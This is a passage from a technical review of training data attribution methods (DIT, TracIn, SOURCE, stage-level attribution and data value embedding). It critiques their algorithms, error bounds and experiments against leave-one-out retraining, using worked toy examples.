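The algorithm does unnecessary work because it passes both vectors through the same transition matrices, while the score uses only their difference. It could instead carry a single vector and subtract q(t1) when it reaches the start of the window, which would save one of the two Hessian-vector products at every earlier training step. The pseudocode handles one example, but neither vector depends on z for the queries in the table, so the same pass can score every training example, as in Hara and colleagues' method.

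Computing a full history takes longer. Scoring each epoch of a 20-epoch run requires the gap at 20 different steps, and each gap requires a pass back to step 0. Together these passes cover 10.5 times as many steps as the run itself. If the user instead asks question A and measures each epoch's effect at the end of that epoch, each pass covers only its own epoch, so the 20 passes together cover the run once.

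### Why storing only the window is not enough

Xu and Wu's Algorithm 2 runs back to step 0 and needs the batch, learning rate and parameters at every step on the way. To query a window between steps 9,000 and 10,000, the user must therefore have stored this data for all 10,000 steps. This contradicts Xu and Wu's suggestion that W need only cover the windows the user may later ask about.

The problem does not arise for windows that begin at step 0, such as the full run and the first epoch, the two windows for which the paper's appendix compares resource use. For these windows, the user must still save the initial parameters separately, because the gradient at step t requires θ_t, but the record for that step holds θ_(t+1).

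Storing a copy of the model at every step soon takes a lot of space. The largest model that Xu and Wu used has 86 million parameters. At four bytes per parameter, one copy takes up 344 MB, and copies from a thousand steps take up 344 GB.

They therefore offer a version that uses checkpoints. Algorithm 3 saves the batches and learning rates at every step but the parameters only at intervals, such as once per epoch. Algorithm 4 loads the last checkpoint before the window, reruns the recorded steps up to t2 to recover the parameters that weren't saved, and then works backward. Xu and Wu describe the result as accurate for any window.

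However, the backward part of Algorithm 4 stops at t1, where it sets u₁ to q(t1) but never uses it, so the score omits the contribution of earlier uses. Algorithm 4 is meant to return the same score as Algorithm 2, but for training example a in the window [2, 4] it returns −0.375, while Algorithm 2 returns 0. The value −0.375 is the correct answer to question A, measured at the end of the window. Both algorithms are useful, but a user who switches from Algorithm 2 to Algorithm 4 to save disk space gets the answer to a different question without any warning.

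The figure of −0.375 also assumes corrected indexing. Algorithm 3 saves θ_(t+1) under the label t, and Algorithm 4 loads it as θ_t, so the rerun starts one step ahead of the batches it uses. The pseudocode as written, with a checkpoint every two steps, gives −0.19. A programmer would probably notice and fix this error, but the early stop is harder to notice because the scores it produces look reasonable.

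To answer question B from checkpoints, the user has to continue the backward pass past t1 to step 0. They can do this by repeatedly loading the previous checkpoint, rerunning training from there to the next one, and working backward through those steps. This keeps memory use low but requires recomputing the whole run up to t2, however short the window is.

### An error bound that soon becomes uninformative

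Xu and Wu prove a bound on the expected distance between the estimated and true change in the parameters over a window:

error ≤ (K/M_H) × (e^(M_H η_max (t2 + 1)) + e^(M_H η_max (t1 + 1)) − 2), with K = L_H M²/2 + ε_H M

The symbols have the following meanings:

- M_H is an upper limit on the size of any example's Hessian.
- η_max is the largest learning rate.
- M is an upper limit on the gap between the real run and the run without the example.
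- L_H limits how quickly the Hessian changes as the parameters move.
- ε_H limits how much the batch's Hessian changes when the example leaves it.

The theorem also assumes that gradients are bounded and change at a bounded rate, and that the learning rate is at most 1/L_H. It does not require a convex loss or convergence, which Xu and Wu present as a main advantage over the influence function. The first part of K accounts for the error of the linear approximation, and the second accounts for the removed example's curvature, which causes the repeated-use error.

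The bound is false as stated. The run with four examples at x = 4, 0, 0 and 0 from the previous section is a counterexample. Each loss has a Hessian of 1 everywhere, so L_H is 0. The average Hessian is 1 with or without the first example, so ε_H is also 0. The bound is therefore zero for every window, but the estimated effect of the first example over the full run settles at −0.75 instead of the true −1. The mistake in the proof is to average the Hessians of the remaining examples over the smaller batch, when the leave-one-out run still divides by the original batch size.

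Dividing by the original size fixes this step, and ε_H can then be as large as M_H divided by the batch size. The theorem also defines η_max and M over only the steps inside the window, but the error builds up from step 0, so both must cover the whole run up to t2. This matters whenever the learning rate falls during training.

The repaired bound is still of little use for long runs. Suppose the loss is exactly quadratic, so that the linear approximation introduces no error, and each batch has 100 examples. Suppose also that M_H η_max is 0.01, for example because the largest curvature is 10 and the learning rate is 0.001. For windows of 100 steps, the bound has these values, as multiples of M:

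| Window | Bound on the error |
|---|---|
| [0, 100] | 0.018 |
| [400, 500] | 2.0 |
| [900, 1,000] | 304 |
| [1,900, 2,000] | 6.7 million |

Neither Δ_t1 nor Δ_t2 can be larger than M, so the change between them is at most 2M. Estimating zero for every example would therefore give an error of at most 2M, which by step 500 is a better guarantee than the bound. With a learning rate ten times higher, this happens at about step 50. All four windows have the same length, so the bound grows only because they come later in the run.

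Xu and Wu acknowledge that the bound grows exponentially and describe it as a worst case. Actual errors can be far smaller, because training often shrinks the gap between the runs, while the proof allows for every step enlarging it. The evidence for DIT's accuracy therefore has to come from the experiments.

### Four patterns over 20 epochs

Before testing DIT, Xu and Wu used retraining to find out whether influence varies over time. In their study of 256 examples, they left out one example for one epoch at a time over 20 epochs, and repeated this with 16 random seeds for ten combinations of model and dataset. The models were logistic regression, a network with two hidden layers of eight units and, for images, a small convolutional network. The data were census records, newsgroup posts, handwritten digits and handwritten letters.

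They standardised the changes in loss within each epoch by subtracting the average over the examples and dividing by the standard deviation. Then they fitted a straight line to each example's 20 values. They called examples with a significant downward slope "early influencers" and those with a significant upward slope "late bloomers". The rest were "stable" or "highly fluctuating", depending on how much their values varied.

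Stable examples were the largest group in every case, ranging from 65% for logistic regression on census records to 98% for the network on the same records. Late bloomers made up 1% to 21% of examples, early influencers 0.3% to 12%, and highly fluctuating examples 1% to 10%.

Standardising makes these labels relative. A late bloomer gained importance compared with the other examples, but its own effect may have shrunk, because the loss changes became smaller as the models converged. The shares also varied considerably between seeds. For the convolutional network on digits, late bloomers averaged 12% with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points.

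The study doesn't depend on any estimator, and it is good evidence that a minority of examples have an uneven history. But it answers question A for each epoch, so it can't confirm DIT's scores under question B. Xu and Wu did not compare DIT's scores for individual epochs with these retraining results.

### Agreement with retraining

Xu and Wu tested DIT's accuracy over the whole run to compare it fairly with the influence function, which can measure an example's effect only on the final model. The table gives the average Kendall's tau, over 16 seeds, between each method's scores and the results of full leave-one-out retraining.

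| Data | Logistic regression: DIT | Logistic regression: influence function | Network: DIT | Network: influence function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Digits | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.19 |

DIT performed best in every case. The 0.99 correlation in the paper's abstract is the Pearson correlation for logistic regression on census records and newsgroup posts. For the network, the Pearson correlations were between 0.85 and 0.95.

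For the full run, however, DIT is the same estimator as SGD-influence, because the gap at step 0 is zero and Δ_T − Δ_0 equals Δ_T. These results are therefore a new test of the 2019 method, and they are much better than the earlier ones. On digits, the tau is 0.90 here, whereas Hara and colleagues got 0.45 for a network that also had two layers of eight units, and Shi and colleagues later got 0.40 with the uncorrected estimator. All three used the same formula, so the differences must come from experimental choices such as the learning rate, the number of epochs and the choice of examples, which makes a high correlation in one setup weak evidence about another.

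Xu and Wu also split the network's digit results by the four patterns. Tau was between 0.87 and 0.92 for stable, early and late examples but only 0.63 for the highly fluctuating ones, with a standard deviation of 0.21. The influence function did no better than chance on the fluctuating group, with a tau of −0.09.

None of these tests used an inner window, and accuracy over the full run doesn't guarantee accuracy within one. The score for an inner window is the difference between two estimates, which may both be large compared with the change between them. In the one-parameter run, the estimate is 20% too small for the whole run but misses the change in [2, 4] completely. Late windows are a particular concern because the repeated-use error grows over many epochs.

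The missing test would have taken little extra computation, because Xu and Wu had already done the leave-one-out retraining. Each leave-one-out run passes through t1 and t2, so measuring the test loss at those two steps, both in that run and in the run on the full data, gives the true answer to question B.

### Early and late rankings

Xu and Wu used DIT's scores for inner windows to compare the rankings of examples early and late in training. They chose the windows by fitting an exponential curve to the training loss and dividing the run into early, middle and late stages at the epochs where the actual loss departed most from the curve. The table gives Kendall's tau between the rankings, with the standard deviation over seeds.

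| Data | Logistic regression: early and late | Network: early and late | Network: middle and full run | Network: late and full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | 0.62 ± 0.08 | 0.41 ± 0.15 | 0.87 ± 0.04 | 0.69 ± 0.08 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.78 ± 0.10 | 0.57 ± 0.07 | 0.82 ± 0.04 | 0.76 ± 0.04 |
| Digits | 0.15 ± 0.12 | 0.18 ± 0.21 | 0.81 ± 0.04 | 0.20 ± 0.25 |
| Letters | 0.40 ± 0.16 | 0.40 ± 0.20 | 0.84 ± 0.07 | 0.63 ± 0.17 |

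Xu and Wu conclude that models go through distinct learning phases in which different examples matter. Another possible explanation is the fading of earlier effects, which question B includes. If an example has a strong early effect that later training wears away, it receives a late score of the opposite sign, even if its late uses do nothing. This alone lowers the correlation between the two stages, and errors in the late scores would lower it further. Repeating the comparison with question A, which leaves out the fading, would help separate these explanations.

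Because the middle stage correlates highly with the full run, they suggested that measuring influence in mid-training may be enough. But the scores for the three stages add up to the score for the full run, so each stage correlates with the total partly because it is part of it. If the stages were unrelated, equally variable and normally distributed, tau between any one of them and the total would be about 0.39. The observed values of 0.72 to 0.89, across both models, are well above this, but they could still arise because the scores vary more in the middle stage than in the others. Computing a middle-stage score under question B also requires everything from step 0 onwards, so it saves only the steps after the middle stage.

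They also infer that the pattern of influence depends more on the dataset than on the model, because the correlations for the two models are similar on the same data. The results for the digits and letters support this, but the retraining study's results for the census records do not. About 32% of the census examples were early influencers or late bloomers under logistic regression, compared with just over 1% under the network.

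### Finding flipped labels

The claimed practical benefit of windows is that influence over the last part of training identifies mislabelled examples better than influence over the whole run. Xu and Wu trained models to distinguish ones from sevens on about 256 digits, after switching the labels of 12, 25, 38 or 51 of them. They ranked the examples from most to least harmful and counted how many switched examples appeared in the top 12, 25, 38 or 51. The table shows the averages and standard deviations over 16 runs for two of the four noise levels.

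| Switched labels and model | Full run | First epoch | Middle epoch | Last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, logistic regression | 23.5 ± 1.0 | 22.6 ± 1.5 | 23.5 ± 1.1 | 23.4 ± 1.0 |
| 25, network | 20.8 ± 3.0 | 20.3 ± 2.8 | 20.5 ± 3.2 | 21.3 ± 3.8 |
| 25, convolutional network | 21.8 ± 3.1 | 18.4 ± 4.4 | 22.2 ± 2.8 | 23.6 ± 3.1 |
| 51, logistic regression | 48.7 ± 1.2 | 47.9 ± 1.5 | 46.6 ± 3.1 | 42.9 ± 1.2 |
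| 51, network | 45.3 ± 3.3 | 44.1 ± 3.6 | 45.2 ± 3.3 | 45.6 ± 5.2 |
| 51, convolutional network | 46.2 ± 4.3 | 41.5 ± 7.7 | 47.1 ± 3.4 | 48.7 ± 4.4 |

The evidence for using late windows depends on the model. For the convolutional network, querying the last epoch found 0.6 to 2.5 more switched labels than querying the full run at each of the four noise levels. For the small network, it never found more than 0.6 extra. For logistic regression, it found slightly fewer at the three lower noise levels and almost six fewer at the highest.

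Every gain was smaller than the standard deviation between runs. The gains could still be real, since an average over 16 runs is about four times as precise as a single run, and the convolutional network improved each time. Comparing the two methods seed by seed would show whether the improvement is reliable, but Xu and Wu give only the averages. The standard deviations for the last epoch are also doubtful. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and noise level, they match those for leave-one-out retraining to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

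Xu and Wu do not specify which version of the method they ran, so it is also unclear whether the last-epoch scores are for question A or question B. They present using a single epoch as efficient, but only question A can be answered from a late epoch alone. If they used Algorithm 2, the scores are for question B, and computing them required records of the whole run.

Finding switched labels is a different task from estimating influence accurately. With 51 switched labels and the convolutional network, DIT's last-epoch scores found 48.7 of them, while the ranking from leave-one-out retraining found 46.3. Retraining measures the true effect, so the last-epoch scores must have done better for some reason other than accuracy. A likely reason is that a model late in training has learned the general pattern and has large gradients on the examples that contradict it. If so, ranking examples by their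 training loss might work about as well, without stored steps or Hessians. Xu and Wu did not test this, and the only other estimator they included was again the influence function.

Their largest experiment used ViT-B/16, an image model with 86 million parameters. They took photographs of bramblings (a kind of finch) and daisies from ImageNet, relabelled between 100 and 300 of the bramblings as daisies, and fine-tuned the model for one epoch. They then scored a pool of 1,000 examples that included all the relabelled ones. With 100 wrong labels, they counted how many were among the 100 examples that DIT scored as most harmful, and with 300, how many were among the top 300.

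| Wrong labels | Found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98 | 98.0% |
| 150 | 148 | 98.7% |
| 200 | 199 | 99.5% |
| 250 | 247 | 98.8% |
| 300 | 299 | 99.7% |

Random selection would have found between 10% and 30%, so the scores clearly picked out the wrong labels. The result also shows that the calculation is feasible for a model of this size over a short run. But the conditions were favourable, because the model was already pre-trained, the two classes look nothing alike, and training for a single epoch rules out the repeated-use error. The experiment did not compare DIT with any other method. Its window was the entire fine-tuning run, so it did not test whether DIT can tell one part of training from another.

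## TracIn and SOURCE: estimating from a few checkpoints

SGD-influence and DIT need the parameters at every step, either stored or recomputed. TracIn and SOURCE need only a few checkpoints, which most training runs save anyway. TracIn ignores how later steps change an example's effect, while SOURCE approximates this change with an average for each stretch of training.

### TracIn: dividing up the change in test loss

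The idea behind TracIn is a kind of bookkeeping. Suppose that each batch holds one example. Every step changes the loss on a test example z', and Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, credit that change to the training example used at that step. The ideal score of a training example z is the total reduction in test loss at its own steps:

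TracInIdeal(z, z') = sum over all uses s of ℓ(θ_s, z') − ℓ(θ_(s+1), z')

A positive score means z lowered the test loss. The scores of all training examples sum exactly to the total fall in test loss, because the losses at intermediate steps cancel.

In the one-parameter run, the loss on a test example at x = 0 goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.125, 0.781 and finally 0.195. Example a raises it at steps 0 and 2 and scores −1.156, while b lowers it at steps 1 and 3 and scores +0.961. The scores sum to −0.195, which is the overall rise in loss with the sign reversed.

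The ideal score has two practical problems. It requires the user to choose the test example before training, and it gives no way to divide a step's change in loss among the examples in a larger batch. A linear approximation solves the second problem, because the update is a sum of contributions from the examples in the batch:

TracIn(z, z') = sum over all uses s of (η_s/|B_s|) ∇ℓ(z'; θ_s) · g(z; θ_s)

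The dot product is positive when a small step that lowers the loss on z also lowers the loss on z'. Pruthi and colleagues checked the approximation on 100 handwritten digits from MNIST, using a network with 240,000 parameters. The predicted and actual changes in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978. They had chosen low learning rates and large batches, which make a linear approximation more accurate. The one-parameter run takes much larger steps, and the formula gives −0.375 for the use of a at step 2, when the true change is −0.656.

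### Why a window of TracIn answers question C

To apply TracIn to a window, we keep only the terms for steps in the window that used the example. Each term is the example's direct contribution to the parameter update, multiplied by the test gradient at that step. This answers question C with a query vector that changes as the model trains. TracIn's scores therefore refer to the loss at the time of each update, whereas the scores from HYDRA's fast version refer to the finished model.

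As with question C in general, scores for adjacent windows add up, and a late window requires no records from earlier in training.

But the scores can be far from an example's effect on the final model. In the window [2, 4], the ideal score of a is −0.656. If training had skipped a at step 2, the final test loss would have been only 0.164 lower. Step 3 halves θ in both runs, which divides both losses by four, and TracIn doesn't account for this.

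How much of an example's effect on the parameters survives later training depends on the direction of the change. Along a direction with constant curvature σ, each later step multiplies the change by 1 − ησ, where η is the learning rate. If ησ is 0.01, only 0.7% of the change remains after 500 steps, while in a flat direction all of it remains. TracIn doesn't account for this shrinking, so it overestimates the influence of early examples that change the parameters mainly in curved directions. It can also rank two examples in the wrong order when their effects shrink at different rates.

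### Using checkpoints

The linear formula still needs the parameters at every use of the example. The practical version, TracInCP, replaces them with k checkpoints:

TracInCP(z, z') = sum over checkpoints i of η_i g(z; θ_i) · ∇ℓ(z'; θ_i)

Here θ_i is the i-th checkpoint and η_i is the learning rate in the interval before it. The derivation assumes that training uses each example once per interval, with a constant learning rate. The formula uses the gradient at the next checkpoint to approximate the gradient when the example was actually used. It also leaves out the batch size, but this doesn't change the ranking if all batches are the same size.

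TracInCP's score doesn't depend on when, or whether, training used the example. It can therefore score an example that was never in the training set, and Pruthi and colleagues interpret the result as the influence the example would have had if training had visited it at each checkpoint. They consider it an advantage to ignore the order of the data, since another run would use a different order. But the order matters for questions about a window in one particular run. TracInCP can't distinguish two identical examples in the same interval, and it gives no score for a window without a checkpoint.

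For a fixed number of checkpoints, Pruthi and colleagues recommend choosing them where the loss is falling quickly instead of spacing them evenly. They advise against checkpoints from the very start, when the loss fluctuates. Late checkpoints add little because the gradients are small by then. On MNIST, scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step scores than scores from the last checkpoint did, and adding checkpoints improved the agreement.

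This advice is for scoring a whole run. To compare windows, the user needs checkpoints in each one, including windows where the loss barely changes. If one window has more checkpoints than another, each checkpoint's weight must also reflect how many uses of a training example it represents. Otherwise, the window with more checkpoints will appear more influential.

The 2020 experiments showed signs that influence changes during training. Pruthi and colleagues trained an image classifier for 270 epochs on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the examples deliberately mislabelled. They ranked the examples by self-influence, the influence score of each example on its own loss. The top tenth of the ranking contained more mislabelled deer and frogs at epoch 30 and more mislabelled trucks at epoch 150. Using nine checkpoints together, TracInCP found over 80% of the wrong labels in the top fifth of the ranking,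 while influence functions and the representer-point method found less than half.

As with DIT, success at finding wrong labels is weak evidence that the method predicts the effect of removing an example. When z and z' are the same example, the dot product is the squared length of the gradient, so examples with large gradients, such as mislabelled ones, rank highest.

### What happens to duplicates

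Pruthi and colleagues argue that leave-one-out effects measure influence poorly when a dataset contains copies of an example. Removing one copy may change almost nothing, even though the copies together matter a lot. TracIn avoids this problem because it scores each copy using the training steps that included it.

If the one-parameter run started at 0 and used three copies of a in a row, the parameter would go to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75.

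| | First copy | Second copy | Third copy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct push | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| Change in the final parameter if removed alone | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.75 |

The direct pushes add up to the whole movement, but the leave-one-out effects add up to less than half of it. With ten copies, removing one would change the final parameter by only 0.002.

Leave-one-out correctly shows that any one copy is dispensable, which is useful to someone deciding whether to deduplicate the data. Removing all the copies together shows the effect of the whole group. Measured by direct pushes, the first copy gets four times as much credit as the third, although removing either would have the same effect. TracInCP gives the copies equal credit, but only because it doesn't account for their order.

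### SOURCE: a closed formula for one segment

SOURCE, introduced by Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, includes how later training steps change the effect of an example's update, which TracIn leaves out. It starts from the same sum as SGD-influence, then divides the run into a few segments and treats the example's gradient, the Hessian and the learning rate as constant within each.

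Take a segment of K steps with average learning rate η, average Hessian H and average gradient g for the example of interest. If training draws its batches at random from N examples, the example's expected push at each step is ηg/N. A push with j steps left in the segment is multiplied by (I − ηH) j times. The expected effect at the end of the segment, called r, is therefore

r ≈ (1/N) × (sum of (I − ηH)^j for j from 0 to K − 1) × ηg

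This is a geometric series, so it has a short closed form:

r ≈ (1/N) (I − (I − ηH)^K) H⁻¹ g

When ηH is small, (I − ηH)^K is close to the matrix exponential exp(−ηKH). SOURCE uses the exponential:

r ≈ (1/N) (I − exp(−ηKH)) H⁻¹ g

Along a direction with curvature σ, the formula multiplies g/N by (1 − exp(−ηKσ))/σ. The table compares this multiplier with those from adding direct pushes and from the influence function, for a segment of 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.1.

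| Curvature σ | Direct pushes | SOURCE | Influence function | Share of an earlier change that survives the segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 9.5 | 100 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.3 | 10 | 37% |
| 1 | 10 | 1.0 | 1 | less than 0.01% |

SOURCE matches the sum of direct pushes in nearly flat directions, where the effect of each push barely fades. In strongly curved directions, the effects of old pushes disappear as new ones are added, and SOURCE matches the influence function. The influence function is inaccurate in flat directions because it assumes that training has had unlimited time to move along them.

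The formula also explains the damping term that practical influence functions add to the Hessian. The SOURCE multiplier behaves much like 1/(σ + λ) with λ = 1/(ηK), so a damped influence function is roughly SOURCE with one segment. The learning rate and the length of training then determine the damping value, which users otherwise have to tune by hand.

SOURCE estimates an example's average effect over random batch orders from a fixed starting point, so it doesn't require a record of when training used the example. Trajectory-specific leave-one-out instead measures the effect for the order that occurred. In the window [2, 4] of the one-parameter run, removing a changes the parameter at step 4 by −0.375. If b had come first, no later step would have halved the push from a, and the change would have been −0.875. SOURCE estimates an average over such orders, even when the records show which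 one occurred.

### Chaining the segments

Let D_ℓ be the estimated gap between the runs with and without the example at the end of segment ℓ. During the segment, training shrinks the gap that already existed and adds the new effect r_ℓ:

D_ℓ = S_ℓ D_(ℓ−1) + r_ℓ, with S_ℓ = exp(−η_ℓ K_ℓ H_ℓ)

The gap starts at D_0 = 0. After L segments, it is the sum of the r_ℓ, each multiplied by the S matrices of all later segments.

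SOURCE estimates the constant quantities from checkpoints. Bae and colleagues usually saved six checkpoints, divided the run into three equal segments and averaged the checkpoints' gradients and Hessians within each segment. With C checkpoints, SOURCE takes about C times as much computation as an influence function that uses the same kind of Hessian. A faster version averages the parameters in each segment first, so it takes only L times as much, where L is the number of segments.

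The Hessian is too large to use directly, so SOURCE approximates it in two stages. It first replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which treats the network's outputs as linear in the parameters and, for the usual losses, has no negative curvature. It then approximates that matrix with EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds its curvature from two smaller matrices, one for how the layer's inputs vary together and one for how the gradients at its outputs vary together. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, these two matrices have 2 million entries, compared with a trillion for the layer's full block of the Gauss-Newton Hessian. EK-FAC also gives the main directions of curvature explicitly, so SOURCE can apply the exponential to one number per direction.

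Without negative curvature, S_ℓ can only shrink a change under plain SGD, so SOURCE can't reproduce growth in directions where the loss curves downwards.

For SGD with momentum, where each update includes part of the previous one, Bae and colleagues divide the learning rate by one minus the momentum factor. For AdamW, they treat the optimizer's scaling of each parameter as constant within a segment and use a cruder, diagonal approximation of the Hessian in the exponential.

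### Tests against retraining

Bae and colleagues mainly used the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which tests predictions about groups of examples. They drew 100 random subsets, each usually containing half of the training data, and retrained the network at least five times on each. A method predicts the retrained networks' average output on a test example by adding up the scores of the training examples in the subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual average outputs across the subsets, averaged over many test examples.

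The table gives the results for a small network trained for 20 epochs on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images. In the last column, each method averages its scores over ten trained models.

| Method | One model | Ten models |
|---|---|---|
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| SOURCE, faster version | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Influence function with EK-FAC | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| HYDRA, fast version | 0.16 | 0.17 |

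HYDRA and TracIn both ignore the Hessian. HYDRA used the parameters from every step but did slightly worse than TracIn with six checkpoints. This suggests that for these networks, accounting for how a training example's effect fades matters more than using every step.

SOURCE also did best in two experiments with undertrained models, which were trained for only three epochs on data with 30% of the labels or target values corrupted. As expected, influence functions did worse than TracIn in these experiments, because they assume convergence. On CIFAR-10, however, another method had a higher LDS than SOURCE with ten models.

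The two-stage experiments come closest to testing windows. In one, a network trained for 20 epochs on digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, then for 10 epochs on digits rotated by 30 degrees. In the other, a larger network trained on cartoons, photographs and sketches, then on paintings. The task was to predict how removing examples from the first dataset would affect test examples from the second. SOURCE treated each stage as one segment and calculated S_2 r_1, the first-stage effect that remains after the second stage. The influence function had to pool the two datasets as if the network had trained on them together. SOURCE predicted the retraining results best in both experiments.

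This is question A for the first stage, measured at the end of training. But each example appeared in only one stage, so removing it from that stage was the same as removing it from the whole run. The experiments therefore don't show whether SOURCE can separate the early and late effects of an example that appears throughout training.

They also don't show that it works for single examples. When each subset left out only one example, the LDS dropped sharply for every method. Bae and colleagues attribute this to the noise of retraining.

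In later work, SOURCE has still performed better than influence functions but much worse than exact calculation. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods on GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, using 50 test examples and 400 retrained models.

| Method | LDS |
|---|---|
| MAGIC, which differentiates exactly through the whole run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | 0.39 |
| Influence function with EK-FAC | 0.26 |
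| TrackStar, an influence function with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

The 2024 results thus show what the best approximate methods could do at the time, which is well short of what is now possible. Part of the gap may come from a difference in targets. A score of 0.98 is hardly possible unless the retrained models keep the original seed and batch order, and such a test favours methods that follow one run over methods that average over many. Quirke and colleagues did not test TracIn.

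The LDS also tends to be too low. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) shows that random variation between retrained models divides the correlation by √(1 + λ/R), where R is the number of retrainings per subset and λ is the ratio of noise to signal. The estimated λ was 3.43 for CIFAR-10 and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, so with five retrainings per subset, the scores would be about 23% and 4% too low, respectively. For a given test example, the factor is the same for every method, so correcting for it should mostly preserve rankings within a task, but it matters more when comparing scores across tasks.

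### Which window questions segments can answer

If the segment boundaries match the window, SOURCE can provide an estimate for each of the three questions.

For **Question A**, the effect at the end of the window is r_ℓ. Multiplying r_ℓ by the S matrices of all later segments gives the effect at the end of training.

**Question B** is the change in the gap over the segment:

D_ℓ − D_(ℓ−1) = r_ℓ − (I − S_ℓ) D_(ℓ−1)

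The second term, the fading of earlier effects, still requires information from the start of training, but a few checkpoints are enough.

The answer to **Question C** is η_ℓ K_ℓ g_ℓ/N, the sum of the direct pushes. Its dot product with a test gradient from the same segment is effectively a TracIn score.

The formula for B follows from the method, but Bae and colleagues did not test it. SOURCE also has the same repeated-use error as SGD-influence. It cannot divide a segment, so a user who wants to know about steps 2,000 to 3,000 must make them a segment, with at least one checkpoint to represent them.

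### Where constancy fails

The gradient of an example often changes quickly, especially while the model is learning it. Two examples can have the same average gradient over a segment even if one has a nonzero gradient only in the first half and the other only in the second. If training for half a segment halves the effect of any earlier change to the model, the first example's effect will be only half as large as the second's by the end, but SOURCE gives them the same score. The error is worse if the only checkpoint falls after the model has learned an example, because the gradient there may be close to zero.

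Bae and colleagues note that gradients and Hessians may change drastically during the pre-training of large transformers, the networks behind most language models. A learning rate that rises and then falls causes a related problem, because averaging discards the information about which gradients coincided with the large steps. If training makes only one pass through the data, each example contributes to a single update at a known step, but SOURCE spreads that contribution over the whole segment.

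More segments reduce these errors but need more checkpoints and computation. Bae and colleagues suggest placing the boundaries where the gradients or the Hessian change, but they left this for future work. In their experiments, they divided training into equal segments or split it at the boundaries between training stages.

### The effect of a whole stage

Someone who finds a bias in a model may want to know which stage of training caused it before looking for individual examples. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) defines a stage's effect by imagining a run that skips all of that stage's updates, then continues through the later stages as usual. The effect is the real model's performance minus the imagined model's, so a positive number means the stage helped.

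Their estimator covers SGD with momentum and weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero. Momentum adds a second vector v, a running total of past gradients, and skipping a step changes both θ and v. If μ is the momentum factor and λ is now the strength of weight decay, each later step carries the changes forward as follows:

δv_(k+1) = μ δv_k + (H_k + λI) δθ_k

δθ_(k+1) = δθ_k − η_k δv_(k+1)

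Zhang and colleagues estimate how skipping each step in a stage on its own would change the model's final parameters, then add up these estimates. Multiplying the sum by the gradient of the performance measure gives the stage's score. The sum doesn't depend on the test example, so it can be computed once and reused for any number of tests. However, the method records gradients and optimizer states throughout training, so it needs more storage than TracIn and SOURCE.

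Adding up the effects of single steps can give the wrong answer for a stage. In the one-parameter run, skipping the stage [2, 4] would leave θ at 0.5 instead of 0.625, so the stage's effect is +0.125. Step 2 moves θ by +0.75, which step 3 halves to +0.375, and step 3 itself moves θ by −0.625. The sum is −0.25, which has the wrong sign because it includes step 3's halving of step 2's effect, even though the alternative run skips step 3 too.

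A simple fix is to use the difference between the checkpoints after and before a skipped stage, which exactly equals the gap between the runs at the end of that stage. Only the steps after the stage then require an approximation. Zhang and colleagues use this exact gap to prove their error bound, but they define their estimator as the sum of single steps, so the bound doesn't cover it. For the parameter in this example, the bound is zero, but the sum is wrong by 0.375.

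In one experiment, researchers trained a classifier to recognise enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, using images from the United States, then Spain, then Vietnam. For each stage, they retrained the model without it and compared the true and estimated effects across test images. The correlations were 0.93, 0.98 and 0.74, respectively. Conditions were favourable because they trained only the network's final layer, which makes the loss convex. The correlation was lowest for the last stage, where no estimate is needed because the checkpoint saved before that stage is already the model trained without it.

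These correlations show that the method can identify which images a stage helped most, but not which stage mattered most, because adding the same amount to every estimate for a stage would leave that stage's correlation unchanged. A test on photographs of celebrities comes closer to showing this. Zhang and colleagues divided the training of a blonde-hair classifier into ten stages and scored how much each stage contributed to predicting gender instead of hair colour. Skipping the two highest-scoring stages lowered the log-likelihood of the gender label by 0.11, and skipping the lowest-scoring one raised it by 0.09.

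Under plain SGD, skipping a stage is the same as removing all its examples at once, but the stage's effect is not generally the sum of its examples' individual effects. In the window [2, 4], removing a alone changes the final parameter by −0.375 and removing b alone changes it by +0.625, for a sum of +0.25, but removing both changes it by −0.125. With momentum and weight decay, skipping a stage also differs from removing all its examples, because a run without the examples still shrinks the parameters and moves them with its old momentum, while a run that skips the stage does neither.

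## Data value embedding: storing one vector for each use of an example

Wang and colleagues presented data value embedding at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. The method accounts for the order in which a run used its examples, which SOURCE and the checkpoint version of TracIn ignore between checkpoints. It compresses gradients to save storage and does the slow part of the calculation only once, so each later query takes little more than a dot product.

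### One vector for each use

In the SGD-influence estimate of TSLOO, the effect of skipping one use of an example, only the query vector q depends on the test example. The data value embedding of z at step s is everything else:

e_s(z) = Z_(T−1) Z_(T−2) ⋯ Z_(s+1) (η_s/|B_s|) g(z; θ_s)

The embedding has one entry per parameter and estimates how the final parameters would change if training skipped that use of the example. The estimated change in the loss on any test example is q · e_s(z).

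Hara and colleagues' backward pass gives the same scores, but it carries q through the run, so it must be repeated for each new query. With stored embeddings, scoring a new query requires only its gradient at the final model. In the one-parameter run, the same four embeddings can be used to score a test example at x = 0, where q = 0.625, and one at x = 2, where q = −1.375.

| Use | Embedding | Score for x = 0 | Score for x = 2 |
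|---|---|---|---|
| a at step 0 | −0.125 | −0.078 | +0.172 |
| b at step 1 | +0.125 | +0.078 | −0.172 |
| a at step 2 | −0.375 | −0.234 | +0.516 |
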